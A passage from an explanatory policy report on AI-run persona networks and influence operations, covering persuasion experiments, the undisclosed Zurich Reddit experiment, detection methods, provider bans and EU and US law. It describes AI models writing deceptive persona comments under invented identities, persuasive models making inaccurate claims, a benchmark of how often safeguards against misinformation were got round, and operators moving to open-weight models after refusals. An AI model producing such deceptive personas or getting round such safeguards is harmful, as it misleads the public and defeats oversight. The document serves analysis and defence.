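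This is much better evidence of reach than a view count, because it compares the conversation with what it had been just before. But posts that mock or debunk a story also contain the word, and so do posts from fake accounts. Storm-1516 used influencers who already had followers, rather than relying on many invented personas, and they passed its stories to communities that wanted to believe them. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), US Vice-President JD Vance repeated one of the stories, which would be enough to place it in Category Five.

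### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Published cases can make influence operations look weaker than they are. Careless operators get caught more often than careful ones, and a network that leaves its prompts in its comments is easy to find. Providers also tend to see an operation while its operators are still building it, so many of the operations in Anthropic's report ended before they could have found an audience. A patient operator using an open-weight model might never appear in such a report.

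Other pressures have the opposite effect. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. Journalists write about the fake story that a politician repeated, while the hundreds that attracted little attention go unstudied. If a platform blocks a network's accounts at registration, the operation may leave no public trace. The Clemson researchers picked well-documented stories, which were probably more successful than the average one. Operators also inflate their own results, as in the Malaysian dashboards and the Russian reports about Peru.

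Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the record is good evidence of what operators can do but not of how often they succeed. Even if most detected operations failed, their failure rate can't be applied to all operations.

### Trials of political conversation

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who talks to the model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

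Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Telling them to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, which is consistent with the live advertising test. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points.

Special training mattered more for small models. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. An operator can therefore get a persuasive model without using a hosted one. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

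*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a second series, which tested newer models against people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
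|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

The limited version matters most for social media. Without limits, the models wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When held to about 55 words per reply, they made 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. A persona that writes short comments would lose the same advantage, but it would still argue about as well as a champion debater at a tiny fraction of the price.

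The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when their conversation partner was making things up. An operator who ignores the truth therefore loses little persuasive power, at least within a single conversation.

The effects fade. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 series, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. A campaign that wants to change people's votes would have to talk to them shortly before they vote, or keep talking to them.

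Changing people's opinions does not necessarily change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested conversations about real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament, and found that they raised the share of people who signed by over 10 percentage points. But the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. When people learned a lot from a conversation, their opinions changed but they were no more likely to sign. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 series, a model persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Neither effect was detectable when people were asked to give again about four and a half months later.

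### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Everyone in these trials had agreed to take part in a study, but researchers at the University of Zurich studied people who hadn't. Between November 2024 and March 2025, without telling the forum's users or moderators, they posted more than 1,700 machine-written comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that also supplied the threads for Olejnik's test of small models. Some comments were written as invented characters, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

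Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. According to a draft of the results, the machine-written comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained that it had broken the forum's rules and manipulated people without their consent. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

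Part of the dispute is ethical. Someone who describes a sexual assault to a self-described survivor has a serious grievance if that survivor turns out to be software, whatever the experiment contributed to science. The figures are doubtful for other reasons. Without a published paper, outsiders can't properly check the analysis. The human baseline includes people who write a quick sentence between other tasks, so a system that answers every post at length could beat it without arguing any better than a person who made an effort. A delta may also reflect courtesy, and nobody asked the users a month later what they believed. The comments also combined arguments with invented experiences, and it's impossible to tell from the success rate how much each contributed.

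The experiment is better evidence on the narrower question of whether generated personas can avoid being exposed. They took part in an active, well-moderated forum for months, and its members apparently did not expose them. The Telegram network was exposed almost immediately, and the difference seems to be how well the comments fit the conversation.

Even ChangeMyView is unusually favorable to persuaders, because its users have asked others to change their minds. A person scrolling through an ordinary feed hasn't, and may look at a stranger's post for only two seconds. In the 2026 trials, the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, and the model could answer each participant's own reasons. A single written message can also persuade people if they read it. In the 2025 trials, a 200-word message moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.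 But the researchers paid participants for their attention, which a persona network lacks.

An operator could move its targets into private messages, where a model can easily hold 10,000 conversations, but the operator would need to find 10,000 people willing to discuss politics at length with a stranger. Those who agree may be lonely, unusually interested in politics or already sympathetic, so the average effect measured in a trial might not apply to them.

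### Can a swarm fabricate consensus?

A stranger's post can do one thing that a private conversation can't, which is to suggest what other people think. Schroeder and colleagues, whose definition of a malicious swarm appeared in the first chapter, build much of their warning on this. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. People infer what is normal, and partly what is true, from what those around them appear to believe.
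2. Language models can imitate many people who seem to have reached the same opinion independently.
3. Platforms can't find and remove these accounts quickly enough.
4. An operator can therefore create a false majority and keep it in place.
5. Real people will then move towards an opinion that few of them held before.

They present the harms as conditional, and more likely where platforms reward engagement over authenticity.

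Taking account of other people's judgements is usually sensible, as the kettle reviews showed, but it misleads people when those judgements aren't independent. Schroeder and colleagues make the stronger claim that citizens respond more to peer norms than to evidence. The persuasion trials don't test this claim, but they show that evidence, or what looks like it, is very persuasive when people pay attention.

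*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, a 2025 experiment, comes closer to testing the chain. It compared many accounts posting identical text with many accounts posting AI paraphrases of the same claim. The paraphrases made people think that more of the public agreed, and the identical copies did not, which supports the second step. But belief in the claims did not differ overall between the two methods. People can notice an apparent majority without adopting its view, at least after one sitting. Months of exposure might have more effect, but no experiment here has tested that.

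The evidence on how quickly platforms remove these accounts is mixed. IntelEye could use only about a tenth of the accounts it bought. Reddit said after the Zurich experiment that it had detected many of the accounts itself, but the rest survived long enough to finish the experiment. An operator can lose some accounts and still succeed if enough remain active where and when they are needed.

Sceptics dispute the fourth step. They argue, as Nimmo did in 2024, that distribution is the hard part, because a million posts do not create a majority unless real people see them. Although Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can beat champion debaters, they note in their 2026 paper that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per view. Getting a post to 50,000 people instead of 50 matters more than doubling its quality. Storm-1516 reached an audience through established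 influencers, and the Russian operator in Bangui did so through a radio station, neither of which better text would have replaced.

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, October 2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

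The distribution objection is strong against the idea that a swarm could change national opinion by itself, but weaker for small groups. Ten personas are a negligible share of a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but if they joined a neighbourhood group with 15 regular commenters, they would make up 40% of the voices. Schroeder and colleagues expect that swarms could also look for such groups, mapping who talks to whom and joining the communities most open to the message.

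A small online audience can also be influential. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, which limits a swarm's direct reach there, as Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out. But the people online include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders who shape what everyone else hears on the radio. If they mistake a fabricated consensus for national opinion, the false impression can spread offline without the clues that might have exposed it.

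Chatbots may give operators another way around the distribution problem. In October 2026, just after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the Russian-linked video. People who ask a chatbot about a candidate are paying attention and expect an answer, which makes them a much better audience than people scrolling through a feed. It is unknown how many voters received such answers or whether any of them believed the story.

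### Harm without persuasion

Some operations can succeed without changing anyone's opinion. Linvill thinks Storm-1516 mainly wants to change the subject. If people spend a week arguing about whether Zelenskyy's wife bought jewellery, they spend less time discussing the war, even if most of them reject the story. Politicians may also mistake what people are talking about for what they believe.

Harassment can work without persuading its target. A journalist who gets 2,000 abusive messages in a day may stop writing about a subject even if she believes none of them. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could make such abuse cheap to produce, adapt it to how the target responds, and make it look spontaneous. The target may have left public life before a platform works out that the accounts are fake. There are signs that operators want to use swarms this way. Anthropic describes a user aligned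 with the Chinese government who planned to have many accounts report Uyghur journalists abroad to the platforms, and to have bots amplify attacks on them. Claude refused to help the same user create fake personas on a large scale, and there is no public evidence of how much of the plan went ahead.

General distrust is the most widespread possible harm and the hardest to measure. If people assume that many accounts are fake, they may distrust honest strangers too, or move to private groups, which can be friendlier and safer but expose people to fewer opposing views. Platforms and readers may also start to treat follower counts and fame as signs that a person is real, which would put ordinary users at a disadvantage. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may welcome being exposed, because news of a fake crowd makes people doubt real ones. These are projections. Trust in the media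 and other institutions was falling before conversational language models existed, and nobody has separated the models' effect from that of other causes.

Real people are already harmed when others mistake them for bots. Someone with an unusual writing style, or an unpopular opinion that a foreign network happens to share, may have to prove they are real before anyone will respond to their argument. An operator can exploit this suspicion by accusing real critics of being bots, even without a persona network.

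## What platforms and AI companies can detect and forbid

No single company has all the information needed to tell a generated persona from a real person with unusual opinions. An AI provider can see the prompts and plans, but Anthropic says it loses sight of an operation once it goes live. A platform can see the accounts and their timing but not the prompts, and neither company can see the contract behind the operation. Operators in the Iranian exile network repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract", but Anthropic still could not establish how much central control the network had.

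Companies can combine these views only by sharing leads, as OpenAI and Meta did with the International Burke Institute. OpenAI had the prompts, which Meta could not have seen, so it knew that people in Russia were using ChatGPT to promote the institute and asking for text with no trace of Russian in it. It shared information with Meta. According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the company's investigators then found Instagram accounts for invented analysts, journalists and former officials, with videos in which these personas spoke to the camera. They also found payments that OpenAI could not have seen, about $6,400 for advertising, made in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales.

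AI companies also get leads from each other and from outside researchers. Anthropic found the Kenyan network after OpenAI shared a tip about banned users returning to OpenAI's service. The Central African case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that follows the Russian mercenary group and had identified some of the people involved. This sharing is mostly voluntary, and it can spread mistakes. If one company wrongly decides that a customer runs a covert network, the customer may lose accounts at several others without learning why.

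### What the rules forbid

Meta forbids coordinated inauthentic behaviour whatever the accounts post, and whether the operators are foreign or domestic. As worded, the rule covers a network that promotes massage rollers as clearly as one that praises a minister. But all the networks in the chapter of Meta's report on this behaviour had political aims. A separate chapter on scams covers more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated posts to find victims for gift-card fraud. A business like Doublespeed, which promotes real products through invented people, seems to fit neither chapter.

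Other platforms forbid similar conduct in different words. TikTok bans covert influence operations and fake engagement, X bans artificially amplifying posts, and Reddit bans vote manipulation and impersonation. Platforms' rules on names differ more. Facebook asks people to use the name they go by in everyday life, while Instagram, X and Reddit accept pseudonyms.

None of these platforms bans automation outright. X's automation rules have required written approval for bots that post AI-written replies. Reddit leaves many decisions to each forum's volunteer moderators, and ChangeMyView's moderators had banned undisclosed AI comments before the Zurich researchers posted theirs. Labelling rules mostly cover pictures, video and sound. TikTok and Meta require users to label realistic AI-generated video but not AI-written comments, so a text-only persona can break the rules on fake accounts without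 breaking the labelling rules.

Platforms' rules for political and other content differ most when the content is paid for. TikTok has banned paid political advertising, including payments to creators, since 2019, but it sells commercial advertising. Twitter (now X) banned political advertisements the same year and began allowing them again in 2023. Meta has special rules for political advertisements, but advertising rules don't cover what a page posts for free. Meta describes a network in France and Spain, probably working for Russians, that bought patriotic advertisements with no political content and then showed political posts to people who followed its pages. The network spent about $21,400 on advertising, and about 184,200 accounts followed its pages.

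A provider has to judge a request without seeing the account that will post the answer. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid political campaigning, lobbying, impersonation and spam. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the rule to political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. OpenAI's wording would forbid the Kenyan posts for the minister even if each one named its sponsor, but it would forbid the posts for shops only because they pretended to come from ordinary users.

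A broad ban is easier to enforce because reviewers don't have to check whether a persona is labelled. But it also stops candidates from offering openly labelled chatbots that answer voters' questions. This matters most to small parties, which can't afford the staff to answer those questions themselves.

The platforms offer artificial characters themselves. Meta gave a set of AI characters their own Facebook and Instagram profiles in 2023. It deleted the last of them in January 2025 after complaints, some about "Liv", whose profile described her as a Black queer mother. TikTok has offered advertisers AI-generated presenters since June 2024 and labels the videos. Unlike covert persona networks, these products don't hide that the character is artificial. However, a platform that sells synthetic presenters has a reason to treat an unlabelled one as a labelling problem, which is roughly what TikTok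 did with the Doublespeed accounts.

### Text, behaviour and network structure

A detector can examine what an account writes, how it behaves, or whom it is connected to. Text is the least reliable of these, because short comments provide little evidence and even a perfect test of who wrote the words would not show whether the account was deceptive. An accurate test for machine writing would have cleared many articles from the Russian front organization in Latin America, because unwitting employees had written them, but it would flag a comment that an immigrant had asked a chatbot to correct.

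Behaviour is harder to disguise, because the accounts aren't much use to the operator unless they act together. Meta found a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria in which one group of accounts posted identical messages in very quick succession. Olejnik suggests that generated personas also keep to their characters more steadily than people do, so consistency over months can be a clue.

Network structure is the pattern of which accounts follow, answer and share one another. A commercial operation in Israel, which Meta thinks worked for several clients, had 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts. Automated accounts used AI to write comments that boosted a smaller number of main accounts, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child". Each comment suited the post it answered, so a moderator who read them one by one might have seen nothing wrong, but a map of the connections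 would show many accounts boosting the same few.

Real people also coordinate. Members of a union may post the same message in the same hour because the union asked them to, and a singer's fans may do little online except praise the singer. Investigators therefore need evidence of false identity as well as coordination.

Meta says that detection based on behaviour still works, even though every covert network in its August report used some form of generative AI. However, the report covers only networks that Meta caught, and at least one of those cases began with a lead from OpenAI. Meta also said that it had not yet seen threat actors use autonomous agents extensively at scale. A month later, The New York Times described agent-run networks on platforms including Facebook and Instagram. Either those networks were too small to count as extensive, or Meta had not recognised what they were.

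### A comparison with real bots and people

*Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) tested how closely a simulated network of generated accounts resembles real ones. For the simulation, Ng and Carley invented a song contest whose winner represents a country other than their own. They wrote 169 characters by hand, including fans, critics and news organisations, and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to create more. Separate software decided which accounts interacted, and the model wrote the posts. The simulation produced 45,745 accounts and 77,037 posts.

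The researchers compared these with figures from an earlier study of about 200 million X users and 5 billion posts that classified the accounts as bots or people. The table shows averages per post.

| Feature | Generated accounts | Real bots | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Positive words | 0.003 | 2.88 | 3.10 |
| Negative words | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
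| Abusive words | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Mentions of other users | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

Real bots and real people look much alike in this study, and the generated accounts look like neither. A detector trained on generated accounts should therefore find them easily, but one trained on older bots may miss many. The researchers tested a detector trained on older bots, which is about 90% accurate on the accounts it was built for. It classified some of the generated accounts as bots and others as people, with an average score of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.43 on a scale where 1 means certainly a bot.

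The differences may not last. The generated posts were bland partly because the first prompts were simple, and more detailed instructions brought most of the measured features closer to the real figures. The model's safety training probably explains the lack of abuse. Part of the gap in positive words may come from how the software counted them, because it is strange for a singer's fans to use almost none.

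The network comparison is weaker evidence. The generated accounts formed separate star-shaped clusters, much like a real bot's contacts, while the human network was more tangled. But Ng and Carley had written the rule that decided who talked to whom, so the clusters don't show how agents would choose their own contacts. They also used only one model and did not ask people whether the posts seemed real. The study is good evidence that detectors need retraining, but weak evidence that generated accounts will stay easy to recognise.

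### Why an accurate detector can accuse mostly real people

Even a well-trained detector can flag mostly real accounts when fake ones are rare. Suppose that a platform has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to persona networks, and that the detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts. It correctly flags 950 accounts but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 real ones, so fewer than 9% of the flagged accounts are fake. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real account in 1,050.

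A tip from outside the platform can raise the share of flags that are correct without any improvement in the detector. If an AI provider's tip points to 2,000 accounts, of which 200 are fake, the same detector correctly flags 190 and wrongly flags 18, so 91% of its flags are correct. The greatest practical benefit of sharing tips is probably that the platform can search where fakes are common.

Judging accounts in groups can help for a similar reason. If errors were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging all five real accounts in a group would be 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. But errors in real groups are rarely independent. Five members of a choir who all post about Saturday's concert look suspicious for the same reason, so a detector that is wrong about one will probably be wrong about the others.

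The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the platform does next. Automatic deletion would silence nearly 10,000 real people in the first example, while human review would take staff time. If a platform acts on user complaints without checking who is making them, the people who run fake accounts can benefit from a rule meant to stop them. According to the reports of a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement, operators filed thousands of complaints against Hui Bo, a dissident on X. OpenAI could not confirm this, but X had restricted the account by November 2025.

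### The open-weight objection

Many people doubt that providers' controls achieve anything, because an operator can switch to an open-weight model if a provider refuses a request or bans them. These critics think a determined operator can get around a ban with a few days' work, while honest users put up with refusals and monitoring indefinitely.

A test of eight models partly supports the objection. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) measured how often each model produced misinformation when people tried to get round its safeguards. The attempts succeeded 5.75% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 17% with OpenAI's GPT-5. The rate was 74.25% for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and 80% for another open-weight model with its safety training removed. But it was 71.25% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a hosted model, so the choice of company mattered at least as much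 as whether anyone could download the model. All these models are now old, and the test measured only refusals. A provider whose model fails to refuse a request can still notice a pattern of misuse later and close the account.

A campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi best supports the objection. In mid-October 2025, shortly before she became prime minister, the same user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan it. The plan included posting negative comments, sending complaints while posing as foreign residents, and stirring up anger about the cost of living and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes on several platforms, apparently made without its models. In other reports, the user mentioned teams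 that had tried DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

The refusal did not prevent the campaign, but the campaign achieved little. By the end of November, none of the videos OpenAI found on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four views. According to the user's own report, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Controlling the accounts seems to have worked better than controlling the text. OpenAI also noticed the importance of accounts in another case, where some posts got tens of thousands of views and others from the same AI-generated batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were much more popular. Removing accounts also has limits, because some campaigns place stories in established media instead. According to NPR, OpenAI found that the Russian and Iranian campaigns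 that did this seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

Some operators take risks to use hosted models, which suggests that these models offer them something extra. The operator in Bangladesh worked through 29 Claude accounts, and Iranian propaganda staff got round a block on their country. The Chinese operators who posed as Americans worried about electricity bills used ChatGPT, although they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI says it doesn't know why. They may have preferred its quality or convenience, or been used to it. Providers don't see the operators who avoid their models, so these cases can't show how common such preferences are.

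The lasting effect of providers' bans is harder to establish. Anthropic banned the French agency and the Malaysian platform before either had built a real audience, which probably prevented some harm, but neither company necessarily gave up. The Kenyan operator and the firm that OpenAI called A2Z both turned up at a second provider, and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that operators increasingly used several models at once. Similarly, after Meta had spent years removing their accounts, the people behind Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent covert campaign, split their work into several smaller campaigns. Meta concluded that disruption displaces threats and "rarely eliminates them".

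Providers also learn about operations from their users, which the objection leaves out. The user who asked about Takaichi also had ChatGPT edit reports that described 300 operators in one province and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics. Outsiders know about these claims because the user chose a hosted model for office work. If operators move all their work to open-weight models, the larger loss may be leads like these, and platforms will have to search millions of accounts without them. Provider controls are worth keeping while operators still use hosted models, but a plan for defending an election should not depend on those controls.

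### Identity checks and proof of personhood

Platforms could also make accounts harder to get. Meta found about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta believes their makers were keeping them until they were old enough to look more trustworthy. Requiring a different real person for each account would make stockpiling on that scale impractical.

The simplest check is to ask for an official document. It is also the most dangerous check for people who write under a pseudonym, because it creates a record that connects their name to what they wrote. Criminals can steal that record, and governments can demand it. An Afghan woman who criticises the Taliban, for example, would be unwise to trust any company's promise to keep it safe.

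Proof of personhood is designed to avoid creating such a record. An issuer first checks that someone is a real person who has not enrolled before, then puts a digital credential on their phone. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes this check by scanning people's irises. When the person opens an account, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also produces a code that stays the same for that person on that platform but is different everywhere else. The platform can use this code to refuse a second account without learning the person's name or what they do on other sites.

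If the cryptography works as designed, this protects pseudonymous speakers far better than a passport check. But they still have to trust the issuer and its equipment, and in some countries just having enrolled could attract attention. People who can't reach an issuer, or won't let anyone scan their eyes, are shut out. A strict limit of one account also prevents a teacher from discussing her illness under one name and her work under another. Allowing everyone five accounts would solve that problem but would give a dishonest operator five accounts for each credential.

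A wrongful ban would also do much more harm. Someone whom a detector mistakes for a bot can now open a new account, but a person with only one credential for life might never be able to return. A platform that adopts the system would therefore need a much better appeals process than most have now.

Operators could respond by paying real people for the use of their credentials. If each credential cost $10 a month, 1,000 accounts would cost $10,000 a month. That might ruin a business that sells massage rollers, but a state could easily afford it. Like any identity check, the credential also can't show who writes the posts.

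Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia recommend making checks stricter as the risk rises. A platform could ask only flagged accounts for proof. In the earlier example, this would spare 989,060 of the million users. Most of the 9,990 real people flagged would pass quickly, but if 2% refused, about 200 would lose their accounts. Those with the most to fear from being identified would be the most likely to refuse. Limiting how far an unverified account's posts spread would be less drastic than deleting the account, though readers would still see less from these people.

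In May 2025, after the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive said the site would use outside services to check that users were human, but that the company did not want to know their names. Whether this protects users' anonymity depends on what data those services store.

### Platforms' revenue and researchers' access

Platforms earn money from attention, and a persona that starts an argument can keep real users on the site longer. Fake accounts may also make a platform look more popular than it is. But advertisers don't want to pay to reach people who don't exist, so a platform that tolerates too many fakes risks losing their business.

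Covert political networks bring platforms little advertising revenue. Meta gives advertising figures for five of its nine case studies, and they total about $56,900, compared with annual revenue of well over $100 billion. Commercial deception creates a more serious conflict of interest. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The documents also showed that Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. Meta called the 10% estimate rough and too inclusive.

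A high threshold has a legitimate purpose, because a lower one could wrongly penalize many innocent customers, as the base-rate example shows. It also preserves revenue. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason matters without data on the advertisers that fell just below the threshold.

Independent researchers could check what the companies report, but they depend on the platforms for evidence. Even OpenAI, which had the Chinese user's own reports, could not test some of the claims in them because only the social media companies held the records. Access to platform data has become harder in some ways. X ended free access to its data feed for most researchers in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists used to track how posts spread, and offered a replacement mainly to academic and non-profit researchers.

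Meta publishes technical indicators from the networks it removes, which help other investigators find related websites and accounts. But these indicators can't show how many networks Meta missed. To estimate that, researchers would need a random sample of accounts, including ones that no detector had flagged, with enough information about logins and connections to judge who controlled them. The same information could expose a dissident who shares a computer with a relative. To reduce that risk, researchers could analyze the data on the platform's own secure systems and take away only totals, but the platform would still choose the accounts unless someone independent drew the sample.

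## What the law requires and where it stops

Platforms can close accounts and AI companies can refuse customers, but only the state can impose fines, send people to prison or force a firm to hand over its contracts. Hardly any laws mention persona networks. Which laws apply to a network depends on what its operators hide, where they post and whether a foreign state is behind it.

### Laws on artificial identity

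The European Union's AI Act deals with artificial identity most directly. Its Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, divides the duty to disclose AI between those who build an AI system and those who use one professionally. The Act calls builders "providers", a term that also covers an operator that writes its own persona software and runs it under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50, but a free model that is only a component of a system is. An operator that downloads an open-weight model and builds a persona network around it can therefore take on duties that the model's maker doesn't have.

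Anyone who builds a system that converses with people must design it to tell them they are dealing with AI. In its guidelines, the Commission gives social media bots as an example, and thinks that AI agents should also disclose whom they act for. A persona that disclosed both would give readers most of the information they need. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a court might decide that the Act doesn't require naming the client.

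This duty applies only to two-way exchanges, so it probably doesn't cover an account that posts but never answers anyone. It probably doesn't cover an account whose replies a person properly reviews and sends, either. Police may use undercover AI personas to fight crime if a law authorises them to. Systems that serve only scientific research are also exempt, which would give a firm in IntelEye's position a legal reason to call its accounts research.

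Builders must also put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate, so that software can recognise it. The European Union's 2026 amendment extended the deadline to 2 December for systems already on the market, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling, according to 高 (2026) in the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI oversight enters the stage of 'substantive enforcement'"). One signatory, OpenAI, had extended its marks to audio by August and planned to add text later. Marking is thus least developed for text, which is what persona networks mostly produce.

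In the EU, professional users must put visible labels on deepfakes, which in the Commission's reading include realistic pictures of people who never existed. An account like Chloe Davis would therefore need a label. Professional users must also put visible labels on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters such as politics or health. Short comments with no real information or opinion are exempt, and so is ordinary advertising copy unless it makes claims about subjects like health or safety.

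Text also needs no label if a competent person has checked its substance and someone accepts editorial responsibility for it. A covert operator can't easily use this exception, because the European Commission expects the responsible person's identity and contact details to be public. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the labelling rules don't apply to people who spread deepfakes on social media in a purely personal capacity. This might exempt unpaid enthusiasts who run personas for a political party they support.

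The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two, so an agency with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €30,000. So far, nobody appears to have been fined under Article 50 for running a persona network.

California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, is older and narrower. It applies to anyone who uses a bot to communicate with people in the state. *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. If an employee approves every post, the operator can argue that the account isn't a bot.

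California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies only if a bot's user intends to mislead people about its artificial identity. The purpose must be to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. A user who clearly discloses that the account is a bot isn't liable, even if the disclosure doesn't mention who pays. The law therefore wouldn't apply to invented citizens who write to a regulator about gas heaters, because they aren't selling anything or influencing an election.

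Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that the law exempts platforms and gives private citizens no right to sue, though they might try to sue under the state's unfair-competition law. Public prosecutors can use the unfair-competition law to seek up to $2,500 per violation. There is no well-known case of anyone using the bot law against a persona network.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have widened the law by requiring bots to identify themselves whatever their purpose, but it failed when a committee held it back in August 2025. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that the governor has since signed a bill that, much like New York's law, requires disclosure when an advertisement prominently features a synthetic performer.

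### Laws on hidden sponsorship

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It binds sponsors, the firms they hire and whoever publishes the advertisements. A political advertisement is a message by or for a political actor, or one designed to influence an election, a referendum or a law, normally in return for payment or as part of an organised campaign. It must carry a label that names the sponsor and links to details such as the amount paid. In the last three months before an election or referendum, most sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising. The maximum fine is 6% of the offender's annual income or turnover.

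The regulation exempts unpaid personal opinions, journalism and neutral official information. It doesn't exempt paid posts that look like personal opinions, so paid persona posts for a party need the same label as a banner ad. Authorities don't appear to have used the regulation against a persona network yet, but Google and Meta have stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with it. Covert operators can still reach voters by posting for free from their accounts, but honest campaigns have lost a cheap way to reach them.

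In the United States, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people to register with the Justice Department if they do political or publicity work in the country at the request or direction of a foreign government, political party, company or individual. They must also label the material they distribute, as Piro does for the Hanover Institute's reports. Purely commercial work is exempt, along with some legal, academic and religious work. A deliberate violation can bring up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

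The act works best on people inside the United States who have something to lose. In 2018 prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three companies over the Internet Research Agency's campaign, partly for evading the registration system, but the individuals stayed out of reach. In 2020 they dropped the charges against two of the companies, Concord Management and Consulting and Concord Catering. In July 2024 the Justice Department acted against a Russian network that used AI-assisted software to run accounts for fictitious Americans on X. Relying on sanctions and money-laundering law, it seized two domains the operators had used to set up accounts and obtained a warrant to search 968 accounts. The seizure disrupted the network without an arrest or proof that anyone should have registered under the act.

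### Duties of platforms and the British offence

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their services could contribute to serious harms, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. These harms include illegal content and damage to public health or elections. Platforms must consider how fake accounts and automation might add to them, so the duty covers persona networks, but it doesn't require platforms to catch every one. Smaller platforms are exempt from this duty, including Telegram, which reported about 41 million EU users in 2024.

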